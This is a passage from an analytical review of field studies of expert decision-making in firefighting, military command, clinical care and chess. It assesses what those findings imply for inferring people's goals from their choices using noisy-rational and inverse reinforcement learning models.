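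Researchers can sometimes also test the reasons people give. Maier could tell which hint worked because he controlled the hints. Cohen-Hatton and Honey replayed the video to their commanders after each incident and asked them to recall what they had been thinking. They could also use their virtual incidents to check the answers. If a commander said he had sent a crew into the house because a child was inside, they could give other commanders with the same training the same fire, but with the child safe on the lawn, and count how many still sent a crew in.

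## Do fire and military commanders choose without comparing options?

Most of the evidence that commanders rarely compare options comes from asking them, so it depends on the kind of self-report that Nisbett and Wilson distrust.

### What the fire officers reported

Klein and colleagues approached ten fire departments for their 1985 study, and seven took part. They interviewed 26 officers, 16 of them chiefs. The officers averaged 23 years of experience, and all had at least 12. They described 32 incidents: 29 fires, two rescues and a gas leak. One oil fire counts as three incidents, and another fire counts as two because two officers of different rank described it. The researchers identified 156 decision points, about five per incident.

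The researchers had expected commanders to compare only two options at a time, because they would not have time for more. They thought this hypothesis was radical, but it proved too conservative. The commanders hardly ever reported comparing options, so they did not feel that they had been making decisions.

At 127 of the 156 points, or 81 percent, the officer recognized the type of situation and knew from experience what to do. These include three points at which the officer recalled a particular past incident. At 18 points (12 percent) the officer weighed options against each other. At the other 11 (7 percent) the situation was unfamiliar and the officer had to devise a response. The officers estimated that they made 78 percent of the decisions in under a minute. Those estimates exclude the time they spent working out what was going on, which Klein and colleagues came to think was often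 the most important part.

The 18 deliberated decisions would be the most useful for inferring an officer's goals. At the gas leak, the commander was afraid that gas would start fires in nearby houses. When he came to an empty one, he considered whether to break in or look for the owners or a key. He decided not to break in because he was sensitive about the public seeing firefighters as "ax-wielding morons". An observer who knew that he had considered both options could conclude that he would accept some delay to protect his department's reputation. Without knowing that, the observer might think he walked away because he had judged the house to be safe.

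Another commander could no longer contain a fire and had to choose which neighboring buildings to save. He picked the newer ones, on the side that seemed most in danger. Once these commanders were confident that each option was worth considering, they chose between them based on a single overriding consideration, such as safety or time. None of them rated each option on a list of criteria and added up the scores.

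Outside the oil fire, officers deliberated at ten decision points, and at five of these they took less than a minute. So a fast decision is not, by itself, evidence that a commander had only one option in mind.

One rescue doesn't fit neatly into any of the categories. A driver lay unconscious in a crashed car whose doors wouldn't open, and firefighters were yelling for the "jaws of life", a hydraulic tool for prying metal apart. Using it was standard procedure, but the commander noticed that the crash had severed the roof supports and realized that his crew could push the roof off and lift the driver out. He imagined the whole maneuver at least twice, including how they would support and turn the driver, then ordered it, and it worked.

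Klein and colleagues use this rescue to show how commanders test an option by imagining it. But nothing in their account suggests that the standard tool would have failed, so someone who took the first workable option would presumably have used it. The commander seems to have thought that lifting the roof would be better, which is a kind of comparison, even if he never imagined both methods in the same detail.

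### A fire nobody recognized

The oil fire started in midwinter, with a wind chill of −40°F, when a storage tank ruptured at a pumping station and the oil caught fire. The flames rose more than 50 feet. Pipes from the station ran under the whole town, and other tanks looked ready to explode. The site had no water and very little foam. Crews came from six small towns, and most of the firefighters wore masks against the cold, so it was hard to tell who was in charge.

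None of the firefighters had seen a fire like it. They spent two days trying to work out what to do, then took the third off to plan. "Our heads were like stone," the commander said. The fire took a week to contain. Klein and colleagues give most of the credit to consultants who had experience with fires of this size and could immediately see what was needed.

Officers decided by recognition at only 10 of the 22 decision points at this fire, compared with 117 of 134 elsewhere. The local officers deliberated at eight of the others and had to devise an option at four. The contrast with the consultants suggests that experience made the difference, since both groups faced the same fire. But the consultants were not interviewed, so nobody analyzed how they decided.

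Decisions at the oil fire were also less urgent than at the other incidents. The researchers rated time pressure on a four-point scale and placed 92 of the 134 decision points at other incidents in the top two levels, but only 3 of the 22 at the oil fire. The officers there also decided mostly in groups, and people who have to agree on a plan will usually discuss more than one. The oil fire therefore can't show how much of the extra deliberation came from inexperience and how much from having more time and deciding in groups.

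It also suggests a difficulty for goal inference. An observer is more likely to see commanders compare options in unfamiliar emergencies, but these officers were unsure of their options' advantages and disadvantages. Because they didn't know which option would serve their goals, their choices may have reflected those goals less faithfully than a routine decision would.

### How far to trust the count

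The officers were recalling decisions that had often taken seconds. Nineteen of the 32 incidents had happened within the previous year, but 11 were more than three years old. An officer might remember a fire well and still forget an option he briefly considered before giving an order.

The percentages also depend on what counts as a decision point. Officers usually could not think of any alternative to what they had done, so the interviewers asked what a novice might have been foolish enough to try, or suggested something themselves. The interviewers counted the moment as a decision point as long as they could find two options. This makes recognition look more common, because an officer is unlikely to have weighed an option that only a novice would consider.

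How much this matters is uncertain, because the researchers don't report how many alternatives they supplied. But even if half of the 127 recognition points were artificial in this way and were dropped, recognition would still account for about 69 percent of the remaining points. Forgetting would reverse the result only if officers had compared options without reporting it at 61 of the 127 points, which would make comparison the majority.

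Sorting the decisions also required judgment. Each incident took three to seven hours to code, and the researchers never formally measured whether two people would code the same incident the same way. Instead, another member of the team criticized each analysis, and then the two lead researchers reread it. Their report contains some inconsistencies. The tables list 18 decisions in which an officer deliberated, but the discussion mentions relative evaluation in only 16. The text gives the share of deliberated decisions at the oil fire as roughly 59 percent, but the tables imply 36 percent. These problems don't change the overall conclusion, but they are a reason not to treat 81 percent as a precise measurement.

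Klein and colleagues asked for fires that were challenging or out of the ordinary, and they argue that this should have favored deliberation. They are partly right, because if commanders rarely compare options at difficult fires, they probably do so even less at easy ones. However, officers described only 12 of the 32 incidents as primarily non-routine, and many of the decisions within the difficult incidents were routine.

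The best evidence in the study's favor is how the interviewers asked their questions. They looked first for signs that an officer had compared options, calculated or followed a rule, and asked about other ways of deciding only when they found none. The officers firmly insisted that they had not considered the alternatives the interviewers suggested. Their answers also contradicted the researchers' hypothesis, so it is hard to explain the finding as officers telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

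The Army institute's technical director wrote in the foreword that the study had validated the basic approach. The researchers were more cautious, presenting their data as a source of hypotheses rather than "firm evidence" for the recognition-primed model. The interviews make it likely that experienced fire officers seldom remember comparing options, but evidence that relies less on memory would help show how often they actually compare them.

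### Commanders on camera

Klein and colleagues tried riding along on fire calls in 1985, but serious fires were too rare to justify having observers wait for them. Thirty years later, Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey (2015) collected footage from the helmet cameras of British incident commanders at 33 incidents, ranging from those with little threat to life to major road accidents. Coders labeled the footage in much the same way as the videos from the later training experiments.

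Under British guidance, commanders were supposed to gather information, consider alternative courses of action, form a plan and then act. In video of incidents, they went straight from assessment to action significantly more often than they went from assessment to planning. This was true from the start of the incidents, when one might expect the most planning.

Cohen-Hatton and Honey offer two interpretations. Commanders may often act without forming a plan, because the situation brings the action to mind, as in Klein's model. Or they may form and evaluate plans reliably but silently, so the plans don't appear on the recording. The training experiments don't show which is right, because the course could have taught commanders to plan, or just to voice plans they would have made anyway.

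The footage still improves on the 1985 interviews because it doesn't depend on what commanders remember. Cohen-Hatton and colleagues also played it back to the commanders to help them recall what they had been thinking. An American officer's memory of a fire three years earlier and a British commander's behavior on video could be misleading in different ways, so their agreement is stronger evidence than either alone.

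But planning is different from comparing options. A commander who says, "We'll take a hose in through the front and protect the stairs," has formed a plan but may have considered nothing else. If another commander silently weighs the front against the back for five seconds and then gives an order, he will seem to coders to have gone straight from assessment to action. Even correct labels would therefore show how often commanders planned out loud, not how many options they considered.

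### At sea and in tanks

In *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center*, Kaempf, Miller and Wolf (1993) studied experienced crews of cruisers like the USS Vincennes. They interviewed 31 people with the method Klein had used and analyzed 183 decisions from 14 real incidents. When deciding what to do, these people came up with 95 percent of the options through recognition, and they compared several options in only 5 percent of the decisions.

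That percentage covers only decisions about what to do. Of the 183 decisions, 103 were about what was happening, for example whether an approaching aircraft was hostile. That leaves at most 80 about what to do, so the crews compared options in no more than about four. Kaempf and colleagues found that crews assessed the situation by matching its features to something familiar or by building a story that explained the events. They conclude that people under time pressure usually satisfice and rely heavily on their diagnosis of the situation.

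If the crew's main task is to work out what they are facing, most of the variation in their orders may come from their beliefs rather than their goals. Suppose a learner is given the Vincennes crew's order to fire and the fact that the aircraft was an airliner, but not the fact that the crew had mistaken it for an attacker. It could wrongly infer that the crew wanted to shoot down an airliner. It could make this mistake even if the crew had carefully compared firing with holding fire.

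Brezovic, Klein and Thordsen (1990), in *Decision Making in Armored Platoon Command*, studied a much less experienced group, 21 new lieutenants learning to command tank platoons at Fort Knox, Kentucky. The researchers followed them from the third to the sixth day of a week of field exercises, with one researcher riding in the lieutenant's tank. After each exercise, an instructor who had ridden on the same tank listed the most difficult decisions, and a researcher asked the lieutenant about them, usually within an hour.

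The researchers could classify 55 decisions. The students relied on recognition in 23, or 42 percent, and compared alternatives in the other 32. In 14 of those 32, they compared interpretations of the situation, such as where the enemy might be. They compared possible actions in only 18 decisions, about a third of the total. This matters for goal inference because choosing between two theories about the enemy does not express a preference between two actions.

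| Who decided | Decisions classified | Compared possible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Fire officers at familiar types of incident (Klein and colleagues) | 134 | 10 (7%) |
| Fire officers at the oil fire (Klein and colleagues) | 22 | 8 (36%) |
| Experienced cruiser crews (Kaempf and colleagues) | At most 80 about what to do | 5% |
| Student tank commanders (Brezovic and colleagues) | 55 | 18 (33%) |

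The table fits the idea that people compare options when they lack the experience to recognize what to do. Brezovic and colleagues say their results confirm this idea, but that is too strong, because they compared tank students with fire officers, who do a different job. They didn't classify how the tank instructors made decisions, because the instructors weren't in command. The students' use of recognition also didn't rise steadily over the four days of observation, though that is a short time in which to become an expert. They used it in 6 of 11 decisions on the first day, then in 3 of 13, 5 of 12 and 9 of 19.

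Some features of the method may have raised the count, and others may have lowered it. Before their interviews, students attended a review where instructors discussed what the students had done. A student who heard about an alternative there might later have remembered considering it, so a researcher sat in on the reviews to keep track of this. On the other hand, when a student knew what to do and was only waiting for the right moment, the researchers counted the decision as recognition unless they saw signs of a comparison. They also counted a decision as recognition when the student considered several options one at a time, as Klein's model allows.

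The students drew on specific memories far more than the fire officers had. They mentioned 26, about one for every two decisions, but by the instructors' accounts only 13 were clearly helpful. One student chose a route because it had been fine about two weeks earlier, without considering how the weather had changed the ground since then. A learner inferring his goals might have assumed he knew the route's current condition and concluded that he didn't mind getting stuck.

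Another student's platoon left a broken-down tank in an area the enemy was expected to enter. The company commander radioed to ask what he would do about its crew, and the student ordered his other three tanks back to fetch them. The instructor immediately overrode him, because the order put three tanks at risk for the sake of one and the stranded crew should already have been making their own way back while the others covered them. The instructor saw the order as bad reasoning, and he may have been right, since the student gave it only after the commander asked about the crew. Someone looking at the order alone might conclude instead that the student put rescuing comrades above everything else.

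### Commanders who went over it again and again

Experienced commanders do sometimes deliberate, even to excess. For *Redundant Deliberation about Negative Consequences*, Power and Alison interviewed 31 police, fire and ambulance commanders in northwest England. The commanders averaged 24 years of service, about the same as the American fire officers, and the interviews used a later version of the same method.

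These commanders described imagining what might go wrong if they acted and if they didn't. They wanted to save lives but also to prevent harm, for instance to their own crews, and they went over this trade-off more than was useful. They said their experience and sense of responsibility as commanders eventually gave them the confidence to act.

The two sets of interviews may be less contradictory than they seem. Klein and colleagues analyzed every significant decision in an incident, including routine ones. Power and Alison asked each commander for a difficult decision with serious consequences that would be very hard to reverse. Commanders may rarely compare options overall but often do so in their hardest decisions. Power and Alison deliberately didn't count how often, because their interviewers followed up whatever each commander brought up, which they thought would make percentages misleading.

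Klein describes an older theory, by the psychologist Kenneth Hammond, that is compatible with both findings. Hammond holds that decisions lie on a continuum from intuitive to analytical, and that conditions such as the time and information available determine where each one falls. If so, it would help someone building a learner to know which decisions commanders compare options for, since one demonstrator model may not suit them all.

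It would help goal inference if commanders deliberated most when their goals conflicted. A commander who weighs sending a crew in against keeping them out faces a choice that would show how much risk he accepts to save a life. The noisy-rational model might describe this choice fairly well, and the two options, deploy or wait, would be easy to specify.

Deliberation can also stop people from choosing at all. Power and Alison cite a simulated plane crash over a city, in which several agencies had unclear goals and no deadline for a decision. Commanders kept seeking information within their own agencies instead of coordinating. Power and Alison call this decision inertia, in which a commander wants to act but keeps reassessing the problem and never commits. To an observer, this looks the same as a decision to wait, so a learner might infer that a commander was protecting his crew when he was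 unable to decide. A learner can therefore misread someone who considers too many possibilities as well as someone who considers only one.

### What would settle the question

To find out how often commanders compare options, researchers would need to record what commanders are considering during an incident. They could pause a simulated incident at random moments and ask the commander to list every action they are considering. Because the moments are random, the researchers would no longer have to decide afterward what counted as a decision point. Coders who didn't know the hypothesis could classify the answers, and the researchers could measure how often the coders agreed.

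Suitable settings already exist. Pascual and Henderson drew on four years of research at Britain's Defence Research Agency into how military command staff make decisions in controlled simulations, and Cohen-Hatton and Honey have used virtual fires. In a simulator, researchers could also vary time pressure and familiarity separately, which they could not do with the oil fire. Interrupting commanders might prompt them to think of more options, so some commanders should go through the same incidents uninterrupted, to see whether they give the same orders as those who were interrupted.

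Researchers could also test whether an option was in the choice set without asking the commanders. They could give similar groups of commanders the same house fire, but make it much quicker for one group to get a hose around to the back. If commanders never think of attacking from the back, this should not change how many go in through the front. If fewer in that group went in through the front, it could mean that they compared the two approaches, or that they recognized a house with easy access at the back as a different type of fire.

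## Do clinicians decide by recognition, and what do rewards inferred from their records show?

Field researchers have interviewed nurses, emergency physicians and surgeons about how they decide, and computer scientists have tried to infer clinicians' goals from hospital records.

### Cues that nurses had not put into words

In 1993, Crandall and Getchell-Reiter studied nurses in neonatal intensive care who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. Kahneman and Klein (2009) report in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that the nurses at first couldn't describe how they knew. The researchers went through particular incidents with them and identified a range of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Related work at a different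 hospital confirmed the findings and led to a training program for new nurses.

In *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, Militello (1995) asked nurses about times they had correctly suspected necrotizing enterocolitis, times they had suspected it wrongly, and cases they had missed. Stories about correct hunches alone can't show how often nurses' hunches were wrong. The disease is a bowel infection that kills 20 to 40 percent of the babies who get it. Militello used the critical decision method with 14 nurses whose managers considered them experts, and who averaged ten years in neonatal intensive care, and with five nurses who had one to three years there. She then divided their stories wherever a nurse's view of the situation changed, which gave 117 assessments, or 3.8 per incident.

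The nurses watched for early signs in the gut, such as a swelling belly or traces of blood in the stool, and for signs of infection, such as a change in the baby's color or activity. They also mentioned the "look of the baby". Nearly all of these signs can have a harmless cause when they occur alone. An experienced nurse who saw one or two early gut signs watched more closely. When two or more occurred together with signs of infection, the nurse usually told a doctor or the nurse in charge, so that feeding could stop. If a late sign appeared, such as a hard or discolored abdomen, the nurse told the doctor at once.

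This fits Klein's account of how experts recognize a situation. It is weaker evidence that experts act without comparing options, because Militello analyzed how nurses assessed babies, not how they chose what to do. The less experienced nurses used much the same strategies as the experts. Militello suggests that two years may be long enough to learn them, but that group had only five nurses, so a small or moderate difference would have been hard to detect.

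### Physicians with five diagnoses in mind

Emergency physicians fit the recognition model less well. In *How and When Do Expert Emergency Physicians Generate and Evaluate Diagnostic Hypotheses?*, Pelaccia, Tardif and colleagues (2014) filmed physicians' routine work from the physicians' own point of view, then interviewed them as they watched the video. Physicians came up with an average of five possible diagnoses, most of them before meeting the patient or within the first five minutes. They ranked these and looked for information that would distinguish between them, usually without conscious effort. They did not fully confirm or reject any diagnosis until test results were available.

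Unlike Klein's fire commanders, the physicians considered several hypotheses about the situation from the start, which Pelaccia and colleagues think was a way of avoiding mistakes. But the hypotheses came quickly and from experience, so recognition may still have produced them. The physicians were also comparing explanations and not treatments, as the student tank commanders often did.

Other research on emergency physicians points to a similar mixture. *A scoping review of physicians' clinical reasoning in emergency departments* (Pelaccia, Plotnick and colleagues, 2019) found 95 relevant studies, but only 21 examined how physicians think. Nineteen of those described both intuitive and analytical reasoning. Experts tended to be more intuitive than novices, although clinicians reported being more analytical than intuitive. If physicians overstate how much they analyze, interviews with them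 will make recognition look rarer than it is.

Video should help with this, but only if the interview takes place soon after filming. In *Using Video Ethnography and Stimulated Recall Interviews to Describe the Diagnostic Process*, a study at two American emergency departments, the interviews took place an average of 59 days later. The researchers acknowledge that they can't be certain the physicians' words matched their thoughts during filming.

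Keeping several diagnoses open makes a physician's goals harder to infer. Suppose a physician orders a scan whenever the chance of a blood clot, multiplied by the harm of missing one, exceeds the burden of the scan. If the physician thinks the chance is 20 percent, ordering the scan implies that they consider missing a clot at least 5 times as bad as the burden of an unnecessary scan, and if they think it is 2 percent, at least 50 times as bad. A learner that gets the physician's estimate of the chance wrong by a factor of ten will get this minimum wrong by the same factor.

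The physician may also have ordered the test for reasons that have little to do with the clot. The 2019 review found that fear of litigation influences which tests physicians order and makes them more likely to admit patients. A learner would be right to infer that avoiding lawsuits is one of their goals. But a hospital that wanted a system to serve patients would need to separate that goal from concern for the patient, which is difficult because both often lead to the same test.

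### Surgeons who compare

Surgeons seem to compare options much more often than fire officers, at least when the decision is important. In *Surgeons' intraoperative decision making and risk management*, Pauley, Flin and colleagues (2011) used the critical decision method with 24 consultant surgeons, who recalled operations and picked out important decisions. The surgeons made the key decision quickly and intuitively in 46 percent of cases, and by deliberately comparing options in 50 percent. Fire officers at familiar types of incident had compared options at only 7 percent of decision points.

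Some of this gap probably arises because the surgeons, like Power and Alison's commanders, talked about the decisions that mattered most. A surgeon may make dozens of smaller choices during the same operation without considering an alternative.

Pauley and colleagues found no relationship between how a surgeon decided and either whether the operation was an emergency or how rushed the surgeon felt. With 24 surgeons, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, the result suggests that the circumstances of a decision may not show whether an expert was comparing options.

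Pauley and colleagues think personality may influence both how surgeons decide and how much risk they tolerate. If bolder surgeons tend to decide by recognition, a learner that infers risk tolerance by assuming all surgeons decide the same way could misjudge the bold ones more than the cautious ones, and so get the difference in their risk tolerance wrong.

### Rewards inferred from intensive care

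Most early systems for recommending treatment used a reward function that their designers wrote. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* describes several such systems for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and instead infers the reward from clinicians' decisions. In *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019) also inferred a reward from clinicians' decisions, for patients on breathing machines, and reported its weights in enough detail to examine them.

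Yu and colleagues used records of 707 admissions to a Boston hospital, 566 to train the system and 141 to test it. They assumed that every ten minutes the doctor chose whether the patient should be on the ventilator and which of four levels of sedative to give. They modeled these choices with the noisy-rational model, applied to the long-run value of each action. With guidance from doctors at another hospital, they wrote a reward with seven parts, such as keeping vital signs in a safe range and not having to put a patient back on the ventilator. The learner only had to find the seven weights, which add up to 1.

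The largest weights were 0.28 for time on the ventilator and 0.26 for safe vital signs. The smallest was 0.02, for having to put a patient back on the ventilator, though it would be surprising if doctors hardly minded this. Yu and colleagues interpret the 0.28 as concern about the cost of each extra hour on the machine. However, their printed formula adds this term to the reward instead of subtracting it, and the weights can't be negative. Taken literally, the largest weight would mean that doctors like to keep patients on ventilators. This may be a misprint, but nobody asked the doctors, so it can't be checked against their answers.

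Yu and colleagues tested the reward by training a program to pursue it and checking how often the program chose what the doctors had chosen. It matched 53.9 percent of the doctors' decisions in the test records. A program that weighted all seven parts of the reward equally matched 53.5 percent, though Yu and colleagues acknowledge that its weights were very different. The match rates therefore gave almost no reason to prefer one account of the doctors' priorities to the other.

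Programs trained with three other sets of weights, chosen at random, matched only 14 to 24 percent of the doctors' decisions. The doctors' behavior may rule those weights out, or the programs may have matched badly because training failed, since they learned slowly and unstably.

The paper's main conclusion is that doctors pay more attention to heart rate and breathing than to oxygen levels and ventilator settings. Yet the program with equal weights relied on nearly the same information as the one with inferred weights, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the inferred weights. The inferred reward also fitted the better-treated patients worse. It matched 63.4 percent of sedation decisions for patients who had to go back on the ventilator, but 44.5 percent for those who came off it successfully at the first attempt, the group Yu and colleagues call the expert data.

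More recent work drops the assumption that clinicians are nearly optimal. *Smart Imitator* (Perera, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used records of 19,711 patients with sepsis and 7,234 with diabetes. A rule based on clinical guidance picks out treatments that did immediate harm when a better option was evident. The system learns a bad policy from these treatments and a good one from the rest, then mixes the two to make a mediocre one. It then infers a reward function that reflects the differences in quality between the three policies.

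Perera and colleagues judged the result by what it would do for patients. They estimated that their system would reduce deaths from sepsis by 19.6 percent compared with the best competing method, and cases of high long-term blood sugar in diabetes by 12.2 percent. Estimating patient outcomes is a sensible way to judge a system for recommending treatment, but it doesn't test whether the reward describes what clinicians were trying to achieve. Much of the reward comes from the researchers' own rule about harmful treatments.

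### When the record leaves out the reason

All of these methods treat the record as a description of what the clinician saw. But a neonatal nurse may call a doctor because of a baby's color, while the learning algorithm may have only the baby's measurements. Nurses who couldn't at first describe the cues they used are unlikely to have entered them in a chart, so the records probably omit much of what makes these nurses experts.

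Here is an invented example. Some babies have identical charts, and a quarter of them have changed color. The nurse calls a doctor for every baby who has changed color and for no others. The learner sees a nurse who calls for 25 percent of babies that seem exactly alike. With β = 1, the noisy-rational model explains this by giving waiting a slightly higher reward than calling:

r(wait) − r(call) = log (0.75 / 0.25) ≈ 1.1

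In fact the nurse strongly prefers to call in some cases and to wait in the others. Suppose a nurse with the same goals works in a unit with sicker babies, where three quarters of those with this chart have changed color. The learner would infer that this nurse prefers calling by 1.1, and so is more cautious than the first, even though both would call for the same babies. A better model of how nurses decide wouldn't fix this error, because both nurses already choose perfectly.

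Emergency physicians also use information that charts rarely include. In *From Context Comes Expertise*, almost all of 15 expert physicians at three French hospitals said they judged how serious a patient's condition was partly from what they knew about their colleagues. They sometimes did this before the patient arrived. A record might show that a paramedic called ahead, but not that this paramedic calls ahead only with good reason.

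Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to measure how much is missing. They point out that when doctors treat apparently identical patients differently, either some of the doctors are making mistakes or the record has left out what they were responding to. They assume that the doctors are nearly optimal, and look for the smallest amount of extra information that would make the recorded treatments look that way:

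minimize Σ ‖zₙ‖, subject to Σ distance(aₙₜ, π*(zₙ, xₙₜ)) ≤ ζ

Here xₙₜ is what the record shows about patient n at time t, and aₙₜ is the treatment. The policy π* is the best one under the inferred reward, and ζ is how much mismatch the researchers will tolerate. The term zₙ stands for everything relevant that the record omits about patient n. It raises or lowers the reward of particular treatments for that patient when the record shows particular readings. The total size of these adjustments measures how much information is missing.

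The method first sets all the adjustments to zero and infers an ordinary reward from the records, using a forward-looking version of the noisy-rational model. It then holds that reward fixed and adds the smallest adjustments that account for the remaining treatments.

Benac and colleagues first tested the method in simulations where they knew what information was missing. In a navigation task, the average adjustment was 1.2 when one hidden fact determined whether the demonstrator turned left or right, 1.1 when one hidden fact determined two turns, and 2.7 when two separate hidden facts determined them. In a simulation of cancer treatment, hiding more of the patient's condition raised the average adjustment from 0.54 to 0.91 and then to 1.65.

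They then used real intensive care records of patients with low blood pressure. Each hour, clinicians gave fluids, a drug to raise blood pressure, both or neither. The record contained 14 clinical measurements and the time, and the researchers hid different amounts of it:

| What the learner saw | Treatments matched without adjustments | Treatments matched with adjustments | Average size of adjustments |
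|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |
| Time and uninformative measurements | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Everything recorded | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |

Adding the useful measurements cut the size of the adjustments by more than half, while adding uninformative ones barely changed it. So the measure seems to respond to information that matters for treatment. Even with all the recorded measurements included, the ordinary reward failed to match more than a third of treatments, and Benac and colleagues suggest that bedside assessments may be some of the missing information.

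The method fits each patient's adjustments to the treatments that patient received, so the jump to about 90 percent shows how well it explains those treatments, not whether it can predict new decisions.

The measure also depends on trusting the doctors. If half the doctors in a unit had learned to start with fluids and half with the drug, the method would treat the difference as missing information about their patients. It would find nothing missing if all of them started with fluids out of habit, because their choices wouldn't vary. The method also leaves the ordinary reward unchanged. In the example of the two nurses, it could detect that the charts lack something, but the shared reward would still imply that the first nurse slightly prefers waiting.

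Free-text notes might restore some of what is missing, since a nurse can write that a baby looks gray even if the record has no field for skin color. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) uses such notes as a source for the reward. But notes can only help with cues that clinicians can put into words, and clinicians who write a note after the decision may justify it instead of recording what led to it.

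### Comparing inferred and stated priorities

An inferred reward may not describe what clinicians wanted, even if it leads to matching treatments or better estimated outcomes. Researchers could test this more directly by comparing the priorities they infer with those clinicians report when asked about the same cases.

In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, clinicians who treat sepsis said that guidelines and hospital policy largely dictate the first steps, such as starting antibiotics. How much fluid to give afterward was up to them, and several said they had their own approach. The amount of fluid is therefore more likely to reveal a clinician's priorities than the decision to start treatment. To find suitable patients, researchers could use the method in *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which identifies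 situations in which clinicians make very different choices.

Suppose 40 clinicians at several hospitals each make 25 such decisions. Before the end of the shift, an interviewer asks which amounts came to mind and what the clinician noticed that isn't in the chart. The interviewer also asks about trade-offs, such as how much extra risk of fluid in the lungs the clinician would accept to raise the patient's blood pressure sooner. The answers must be expressed as weights so that the researchers can compare them with an inferred reward. *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* describes existing methods that represent doctors' and patients' stated preferences as weights on matters such as cost, effectiveness and side effects.

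A second team, which hasn't seen the stated priorities, would infer each clinician's reward three times, first from the chart alone, then adding the cues the clinician reported, and then limiting the choice set to the amounts that came to the clinician's mind. It should also compare these with a reward that has equal weights, since that did almost as well as the inferred reward in Yu and colleagues' work.

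The stated priorities could also be wrong, for the reasons Nisbett and Wilson give. So the same clinicians would later treat simulated patients who differ in one respect, such as the condition of their lungs, and the researchers would check which set of weights best predicts how the treatment changes. If adding the reported cues improved the predictions most, hospitals could improve inferred rewards by recording more of what clinicians see. If limiting the choice set helped more, the main error would be assuming that clinicians had considered every option. If the chart alone predicted the new treatments as well as anything else, the missing cues would matter little for this decision.

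## How close is an expert's first option to the best one?

Experts who act on the first option that comes to mind may still be close to optimal if that option is nearly always the best. A learner that assumed they had compared every option would then infer their preferences correctly, even though it was wrong about how they think. The "as if" defense of the noisy-rational model requires only that the inferred preferences be correct.

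The central claim in Gary Klein's *Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, a page on his website, is that experience makes the first option an expert thinks of a plausible one. A plausible option works, but it may not be the best one. A learner can conclude that an expert prefers A to B only if A is better by the expert's own standards. Orders given at a fire are hard to score this way, so most of the evidence comes from games and sports.

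### First moves in chess and handball

Klein, Wolf and colleagues (1995), in *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess*, tested the claim in chess, where strong players can rate the quality of a move. Later researchers cite the study as evidence that skilled players think of their strongest moves first. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, cite it as one of five studies in which both experts and novices tended to make better moves when they had more time. Both can be true, since the first move a player thinks of can be better than their other early ideas but worse than one they find later.

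Johnson and Raab (2003) proposed in *Take The First* that athletes think of options roughly in order of quality, stop after a few and usually pick the first. Handball players in their research chose their first option more than 60 percent of the time. Tennis players in *Informational constraints option generation and anticipation* also chose their first option more than half the time. But people may choose their first option out of habit rather than because it is good, so these percentages don't show how good the options were.

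In *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, Medvegy, Raab and colleagues (2022) gave 34 chess players four positions each. The players had 15 seconds to write down a move, 45 seconds to list other candidates, and four more minutes to choose a final move. Two grandmasters, helped by a chess program, rated the moves from 1 (a blunder) to 5 (the best move available). The ten masters' first candidates were significantly better than their second and third, and extra time did not clearly improve their moves. Weaker players' first candidates were no better than their later ones, and their moves improved with extra time.

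This is the best evidence that experts' first options are good enough for a learner to treat as optimal, but it comes from ten people and four positions. The masters' moves also averaged only 3.75, slightly below the 4 that the grandmasters gave to "a good move with a definite goal". So a master's first idea may be as good as the move they would choose after more thought, but still not be the best move.

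Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, repeated the experiment with 92 weaker players. Only about 37 percent of final choices were the player's first move, and first moves were not significantly better than later ones. The average rating rose from 2.32 to 2.93 with more time, a little under half a standard deviation. This appears to conflict with the paper's conclusion that intuitive choices were no worse than deliberate ones.

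### When a familiar solution hides a better one

A learner could treat an expert's occasional poor first options as the random slips that the noisy-rational model allows for, if the errors favored no particular kind of option. Errors that always favor the familiar option are harder to distinguish from a preference.

*Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) describes an experiment that produced errors of this kind. The researchers showed 34 strong chess players a position and asked for the shortest way to win. One solution was "smothered mate", a queen sacrifice that young players learn early, which here took five moves. A less familiar solution took three. Every player noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. All 6 grandmasters found the three-move win, as did 3 of the 6 international masters, 2 of the 11 masters, and none of the 11 candidate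 masters, the weakest group.

The players who had failed then saw nearly the same position, with one bishop moved so that smothered mate no longer worked. All of them found the three-move win. Average club players did as badly on this second position as the candidate masters had on the first, so the familiar solution had lowered the candidate masters' performance by about three standard deviations of skill.

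Suppose a learner watches the candidate masters without knowing their instructions. The players can find the three-move win, yet they play the five-move one whenever it is available. The learner would naturally but wrongly conclude that they prefer smothered mates. Watching them on both boards doesn't expose the error, because someone who did prefer smothered mates would also play the shorter win when it was the only one. Changing the environment helps when the demonstrator is optimal, but here it makes the wrong conclusion look better supported.

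In a second experiment, 36 other players had up to five minutes to find the best move in each of four more positions. This time some saw the best move immediately:

| Players | Saw the best move first | Found it in the end |
|---|---|---|
| International masters and grandmasters | 50% | 92% |
| Masters | 25% | 69% |
| Candidate masters | 9% | 35% |

The percentages show that how often an expert's first idea is best depends heavily on skill. All the candidate masters were far better than the average rated player, yet a learner that assumed they were nearly optimal would have been wrong about most of their choices in these positions. The percentages don't show how often first ideas are best in ordinary games, because Bilalić and colleagues chose positions that each had a tempting second-best move.

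The players who missed the best move kept looking after they had found a good one, for about as long as those who succeeded, so they were not satisficing in Simon's sense either. *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) explains why the extra search didn't help. Eye movements showed that the first idea kept drawing players' attention to parts of the board that fitted it, even when they believed they were looking for alternatives. If an interviewer asked such a player whether they had considered other moves, the player would sincerely say yes, and a learner might then wrongly add the better move to the choice set.

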